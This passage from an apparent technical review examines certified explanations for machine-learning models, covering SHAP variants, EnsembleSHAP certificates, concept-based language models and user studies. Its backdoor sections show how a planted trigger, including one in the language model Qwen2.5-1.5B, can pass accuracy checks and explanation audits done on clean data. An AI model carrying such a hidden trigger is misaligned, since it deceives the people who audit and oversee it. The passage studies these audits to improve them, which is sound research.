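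The two rules can disagree even on a tree with two splits. The example tree tests $x_1$ first and outputs 0 if $x_1 = 0$. Otherwise, it tests $x_2$ and outputs the value of $x_2$. Of the ten training examples, four are at (0, 0), four are at (1, 1), and one each is at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The input is (1, 1), for which the tree outputs 1. The table also includes a second tree that computes the same function but tests $x_2$ first.

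| Value function | No features | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All six scores are exact. The path-dependent rule uses the fact that 80% of the examples with $x_1=1$ also have $x_2=1$. It can't use the share of examples with $x_2=1$ that also have $x_1=1$, because the first tree has example counts for $x_2$ only after the split on $x_1$. A fully conditional rule would use both proportions and give each feature a score of 0.3.

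Unlike most attribution scores, the path-dependent scores depend on how the tree is built, but that doesn't make them a better account of this prediction. The first tree tested both features and needed both to be 1, and the gap between 0.45 and 0.15 comes from how the training examples were distributed. For a single tree, the path is a complete and faithful explanation without scores. A forest with hundreds of trees has hundreds of paths, so people use scores instead.

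### Votes from random subsets of words

Some text classifiers run on incomplete inputs in normal use. In the random subspace method, a base model classifies many random subsets of a text's words, with the other words masked, and the method outputs the most common label. An attacker who alters a few words affects only the subsets that contain them, which makes the vote harder to change.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, turn these votes into an attribution. With $d$ words and subsets $z$ of size $k$, the score of word $i$ for the predicted label $\hat y$ is

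$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr\bigl[i\in z\text{ and }h(z)=\hat y\bigr]=\frac1d\Pr\bigl[h(z)=\hat y\mid i\in z\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the base model. Each subset that votes for the label divides its vote equally among its $k$ words. The votes already exist, so the scores take about 0.03 seconds more. Ordinary SHAP estimates would repeat the whole vote for every altered text, and with 1,000 subsets per vote and 1,000 altered texts that means a million runs of the base model.

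Wang and Jia call the method intrinsically faithful because of three properties they prove. The scores add up to the label's share of the vote, words that play identical roles get equal scores, and the scores rank words in the same order as the ensemble's exact SHAP values. The method does not guarantee that a word with no effect scores zero.

The phrase "not very good" shows the drawback of this. Let $k=2$, and suppose the base model classifies "not very" and "not good" as negative but "very good" as positive. The label is then negative by two votes to one.

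| Word | EnsembleSHAP | Exact SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| very | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| good | 0.17 | −0.11 |

The SHAP values follow the paper's convention that the base model guesses at random when fewer than $k$ words are present. SHAP and EnsembleSHAP rank the words in the same order, but their signs differ because EnsembleSHAP scores can never be negative. A positive EnsembleSHAP score therefore isn't evidence that a word supports the label.

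The scores are closer to the computation than most SHAP values are, in that they count votes the ensemble used, on masked texts that its text classifiers saw in training. They don't explain how the base model reached any one vote.

The experiments measure faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring words and counting how often the ensemble's prediction changes. On film reviews from the IMDb dataset, deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest changed the prediction for 60% of reviews, compared with 30% for estimated Shapley values. The gap was much smaller on two other datasets, at 36.5% to 32% on one and 17.5% to 15% on the other. To save computation, Wang and Jia applied the competing methods to the base model instead of the ensemble, so their scores described a different classifier from the one tested. Even so, in a separate comparison on IMDb, another method, ContextCite,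 came close to EnsembleSHAP, with 56% to 60%.

### What certified detection guarantees

EnsembleSHAP also comes with a certificate. If an attacker changes the predicted label by altering at most $T$ words, the certificate gives a lower bound on how many of the altered words are among the $e$ highest-scoring words for the new label.

To change the outcome, the attacker has to change enough votes, and every changed vote comes from a subset that contains an altered word. The altered words' scores for the new label therefore rise a lot, while an unaltered word's score rises only through the subsets it shares with an altered word.

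Suppose a text has 20 words and the model votes on subsets of 4, with 60% of the votes for the original label and 40% for the other label, spread evenly over the words. Each word then scores 0.02 for the other label. If altering one word changes the outcome, at least 10% of all subsets must have switched to the other label, which adds at least 0.025 to that word's score. Any other word shares only 3/19 of its subsets with the altered word, so it can gain at most 0.008. The altered word therefore scores at least 0.045 and the others at most 0.028, so the altered word must rank first.

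This is almost the reverse of a stability certificate, because it guarantees that the attribution changes when the prediction does. A fixed map that ignores its input would fail, since an attacker could alter only words that the map ranks low.

The guarantee's bounds, which hold with 99% confidence, come from 10,000 subsets of the *unaltered* text, so someone who has only a suspicious text can't calculate them. The theorem also applies to words ranked by their exact scores for the altered text, while the software estimates those scores from samples. The guarantee applies only if the alterations change the label.

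Wang and Jia found that the share of altered words they could certify rose as the explanation listed more words and fell as the attacker altered more. They also applied the method to images, with patches as features and the top 5% of patches in the explanation:

| Dataset | Ensemble's accuracy | Certified share, one altered patch | Certified share, five altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 64% |
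| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 63% |

The base model received only 5% of the patches for each vote. Heavier masking strengthens the certificate because altered patches appear with the others in fewer subsets, but it also gives the model less of the input to use.

### Language models trained on gaps

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness to require *validity*, meaning that the model's training included the kind of change used in the test. Tests that delete words fail this condition for most language models, which are never trained on text with words missing. The definition also requires *agreement*, meaning that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how much each change in a stated family alters the output. Agreement is similar to low infidelity, but it limits the error for every change instead of the average error.

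Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with validity in mind. Training replaces a random share of the tokens (words or parts of words) with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore the original text. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here", so the effect of masking one token is meaningful.

If a token's score were the change in output when that token alone is masked, it would match the effect of masking that token by definition. Steerling-8B instead uses Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from mask to token but never on the vectors between them, although the paper describes the whole path as states the model was trained on. Validity for masking therefore doesn't fully carry over to these scores, and none of the paper's four interpretability metrics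 compares them with the measured effect of masking.

The metrics concern another part of the model, which is additive. Just before the output layer, a module expresses the internal state $h$ as a sum of three parts: a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, a similar sum for unnamed concepts learned in training, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each next token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

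That exactness is weak evidence, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random. The size of the concepts' contribution matters more. At 8 billion parameters, they accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a person could interpret is smaller. A language model used as a judge gave the named concepts' vectors 3.77 out of 5 for how well they matched their labels.

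Guide Labs also tested whether concepts could steer the text of a late pretraining checkpoint. Adding a concept's vector to the model's internal states raised the concept's presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.91 when the prompt described the concept. Steering lowered the quality of the text from 1.11 to 0.97, while prompting scored 1.59. This is evidence that the vectors influence the output in roughly the intended direction. The experiment doesn't test agreement, which would require predicting the size of each change in advance.

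None of these measurements is a certificate. Wang and Jia used EnsembleSHAP to explain a defence built on the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, but they report certified rates only for BERT, a much smaller language model, and for image classifiers. It is unclear whether anyone has published a certified attribution for a language model with billions of parameters.

If the output is a probability, sampling can give confidence intervals for SHAP values at any size, but it takes 2,952 random draws to get within 0.05 of one token's value with 95% confidence. In a prompt of several hundred tokens, most SHAP values are probably much smaller than 0.05, so the interval would rarely show even whether a value is positive or negative.

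## What can a user safely conclude from a certificate?

Each certificate proves one narrow claim, and users will often want to conclude something broader. The table gives an example for each of the four kinds of certificate. The first row is a hypothetical case in which the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues has bounded one patch's SHAP value for the class "4" in the picture of a "2". The other rows use settings and average results from Anani and colleagues, De Palma and colleagues, and Hadad and colleagues.

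| Certificate | Supported | Tempting but unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "With missing patches set to zero, this patch's SHAP value for '4' is between 0.8 and 0.9." | "Blacking out this patch would lower the score for '4' by at least 0.8." |
| Map | "With 99.9% confidence, this pixel's majority label stays 'important' for every change to the image smaller than 0.10." | "The network relies on this pixel." |
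| Sufficient features | "If these 457 pixels keep their values and the others change by at most 0.25 each, the predicted class stays the same." | "The network ignored the other 327 pixels." |
| Circuit | "If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, these 16 neurons give the correct class a score within 2 points of the full network's." | "The network recognizes this digit with these 16 neurons." |

A SHAP value averages the effect of adding the patch to different sets of other patches. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the SHAP bound implies that adding this patch raises the score by 0.8 or more for at least one of those sets. The bound doesn't give the effect of blacking out the patch in the complete picture, because that is only one of the cases in the average.

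A stable attribution map doesn't necessarily reflect the model's computation, because a map that doesn't depend on the image can be perfectly stable. The 327 free pixels may still matter to the model, since they may contain a second copy of the evidence. Several circuits can match the same network, so a match doesn't show that a circuit is the only one.

The supported sentences can still be useful. The third row, for example, would reassure someone worried about small-scale tampering with those 327 pixels.

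### The conditions behind each sentence

A user needs five pieces of information to write the supported sentence correctly:

| Certificate | Quantity | Baseline or replacement | Inputs covered | Model version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | One patch's SHAP value | Zeros | One picture | Original network | Certain |
| Map | One pixel's majority label | Whatever the attribution method uses | Images less than 0.10 away in total | Original network, with a smoothed map | 99.9% |
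| Sufficient features | Predicted class | None, since the free pixels take every allowed value | Images with the 457 pixels fixed and the rest within 0.25 | Original network | Certain |
| Circuit | Score of the correct class | Stated values for the removed neurons | Images within 0.01 per pixel | Circuit compared with the original network | Certain |

"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic. For the map, 99.9% confidence means that at most one image in 1,000 gets a false certificate on average, if the procedure corrects for testing many pixels at once. Over 1,000 images with independent noise, the chance that every certificate is true could be as low as $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

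The model version is easy to overlook because a model can change without any visible loss of performance. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, compressed a text classifier by removing the 70% of its weights that were closest to zero. Its coverage, which is how often a set of candidate labels includes the correct one, was 0.88, still acceptable by their standard. But its attribution profile was at a cosine distance of 0.26 from its reference, above their limit of 0.20. A certificate for the original model's scores wouldn't apply to the compressed model's scores.

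A user also can't tell from the list of covered inputs whether someone has tampered with the model. Anani and colleagues mention backdoors and data poisoning among the known ways to corrupt attributions, but their certificate covers only small changes to the image.

### Two models with the same test results

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor completely. Their *separation theorem* covers every check that depends only on inputs from the test distribution, the correct labels and the model's outputs. These checks include accuracy, coverage and calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies).

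The proof adds an input that is always zero in the test data. For example, take two models with the scores

$$s_1=3x,\qquad s_2=3x+4v$$

and suppose each predicts "yes" if its score is above zero. If $v$ is zero throughout the test data, the two models give identical outputs, so every check of this kind gives them identical results. But if $v$ becomes 1 in use, an input with $x=-1$ scores −3 on the first model and 1 on the second, which changes the prediction. The extra input could be a backdoor trigger, or a sensor channel that is silent under normal conditions.

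The models also differ in their sensitivities to $x$ and $v$, which are (3, 0) for the first and (3, 4) for the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. In a synthetic test with a 12-feature classifier, Shakhovska and colleagues put a weight of 8 on a column of zeros. The outputs on test data didn't change, but the similarity fell from 1 to below 0.19. Once the column became active, accuracy was 0.82 for the original model and 0.41 for the altered one. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that are almost constant. When the column had a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the models' coverage differed by less than 0.005.

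Shakhovska and colleagues call this similarity "explanation fidelity", but it measures how close a model's sensitivities are to those of a trusted reference. The gradient (3, 4) faithfully describes how the second model responds to small changes. The theorem therefore shows that two models with the same test results can have different correct attributions, not that an attribution can misdescribe its model.

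### Does the theorem require access to the inside?

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this failure requires access to the model's decision mechanism. That follows only if the tester can't choose the inputs. The two models are different functions, so a single query with $x=-1$ and $v=1$ tells them apart. If the model returns its scores, a tester can also measure the sensitivity without seeing inside it. Raising $v$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the second model's score by 0.4, a sensitivity of 4.

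The paper states that its theorem covers only information from the test distribution. Under that restriction, according to the paper, nobody can certify a model against this failure if its vendor gives access only to its outputs. But a customer who can send any input to the model isn't under that restriction.

They also list certified robustness among the guarantees the theorem rules out, although a robustness proof can cover inputs that never occur in the test data. At $x=-1$, $v=0$, a verifier could prove that the first model predicts "no" for every $v$ from 0 to 1, but no such proof exists for the second model. If $v$ went only up to 0.5, the proof would succeed for both models, because the second model's score would reach only −1. A sufficiency certificate with $x$ held fixed would distinguish the models in the same way.

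Internal access really is necessary for telling apart networks P and Q, which no query can distinguish.

Internal access may also help when the trigger is hard to find. If a backdoor responds to only one pattern of 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion patterns to try. But internal access doesn't guarantee that an audit will find the backdoor, especially if the audit uses only test data. Suppose the second model's extra term is $8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.5)$ instead of $4v$. It still adds 4 when $v=1$, but at $v=0$ both its value and its gradient are zero. An audit of gradients on the test data would then find no difference between the models.

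Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar limit with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They planted a trigger phrase in the training texts of one class and tested the model on clean texts. When 20% of that class's texts contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 39% when none did. Coverage on clean texts stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, and Integrated Gradients also missed the trigger because the explained texts didn't contain it. The researchers ran each setting only once, but they present the result as a limit of auditing explanations on clean inputs.

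In their experiment with a simpler classifier, the model would have kept its explanation certificate even as an attack on it became much more successful. They planted a cue in messages from Telegram channels, and the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on matched validation data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The attribution profile's distance from its reference followed the attack's success fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79, but it rose only from 0.10 to 0.18 and stayed below the limit of 0.20.

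### Do attributions help people predict a model?

A certificate can at best guarantee that an explanation is correct in some respect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much correctness helps people by setting it at four levels. They showed 200 participants curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on whether one part of the curve contained an added peak or valley. The highlighting showed where to look, but people had to work out the rule themselves.

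Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Correctness was the overlap between the highlighted region and the part that determined the label.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

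Accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and 0.87 lower at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the poor maps misled people or just gave them no useful information.

The top row is the most relevant to certificates, because many participants predicted labels at close to chance even when the highlighting was fully correct. Only 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and 11 of those 23 named the wrong rule or no rule. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

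These results come from one artificial task, but earlier work on images also found little connection between measured correctness and understanding. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from attribution maps and then predicted a model's outputs. Maps that scored higher on correctness didn't clearly help, and on some datasets people did worse with them.

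Importance scores also did little in an experiment on house prices. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, divided 236 participants into groups that received no explanation, importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Counterfactuals show how the inputs would have to change for the prediction to change, and the two kinds used either single values or ranges. People with importance scores did not differ significantly from those with no explanation in how well they estimated the true price, predicted the AI's estimate, or chose when to let the AI decide.

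Ranges had more effect. They improved people's price estimates and made them more willing to let the AI decide. The regression coefficient for that willingness was 3.989, which means a given participant's odds of letting the AI decide were about 54 times as high with ranges, although the effect disappeared when some of the house's features were hidden. Ranges didn't help people predict the AI's estimates either. In their abstract, Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences between the explanation types.

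SHAP plots need a more careful test, because people can sometimes read the prediction directly from the plot. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes this problem for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The bar color with the greater total length, orange or blue, shows the model's prediction. People could therefore succeed at the test by comparing bars, without understanding the model. In a comparison of SHAP and LIME, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), ten participants said they couldn't use the information at all, six of them in the SHAP group.

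Finding a spurious feature is a different task, which Baer and colleagues' experiment did not test because its AI always followed the intended rule. They propose varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, to learn whether people notice flawed reasoning when a correct explanation reveals it.

### Do explanations prevent over-reliance?

Earlier experiments give little reason to expect this. According to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), several studies found that explanations didn't reduce reliance on wrong AI advice, and some found that they increased it. Delaying the AI's suggestion worked better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, 2024) compared feature-based and example-based explanations in a study of 274 participants. The effect on reliance varied with task difficulty and with how well participants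 performed the task themselves.

Showing how uncertain a prediction is doesn't solve the problem either, because experts can still accept wrong predictions. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model that displayed uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The sample is tiny, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether the scores helped or harmed.

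The closest precedent for showing people a certified score is an experiment that showed them the uncertainty of attributions. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) asked people to judge the quality of wines with the help of an AI. One version of the system showed ordinary attribution bars, and another added the uncertainty of each bar. The analysis covered 131 participants, who each made 15 decisions per version.

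Showing people the uncertainty increased their average time per wine by 19.7%, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds, but did not significantly improve their trust, confidence or decisions. A third version shifted credit away from uncertain features, which raised the average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree".

The uncertainty in that study came from imprecise measurements of the wine, whereas a SHAP bound reflects what a verifier has proved about the score. The AI's advice was also good for every wine, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. Even so, the study suggests that a correct interval may take people longer to read without improving their decisions. Wang and colleagues avoided explaining how they calculated the uncertainty because they thought it required too much knowledge of statistics, and the conditions on a certificate are probably harder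 to explain.

No published experiment appears to have shown verified or certified attributions to people, so the effect of certificates on users is unmeasured. Anani and colleagues say that their method makes decisions more transparent in fields such as healthcare and law, but their experiments measure only attribution maps and networks.

Researchers could test the label's effect directly by showing two groups the same attribution maps, labeling them "certified" for only one group, and including cases where the AI is wrong. They could also include a certified map that does not depend on the image, to see whether the label makes people trust an explanation that contains no information about the model.
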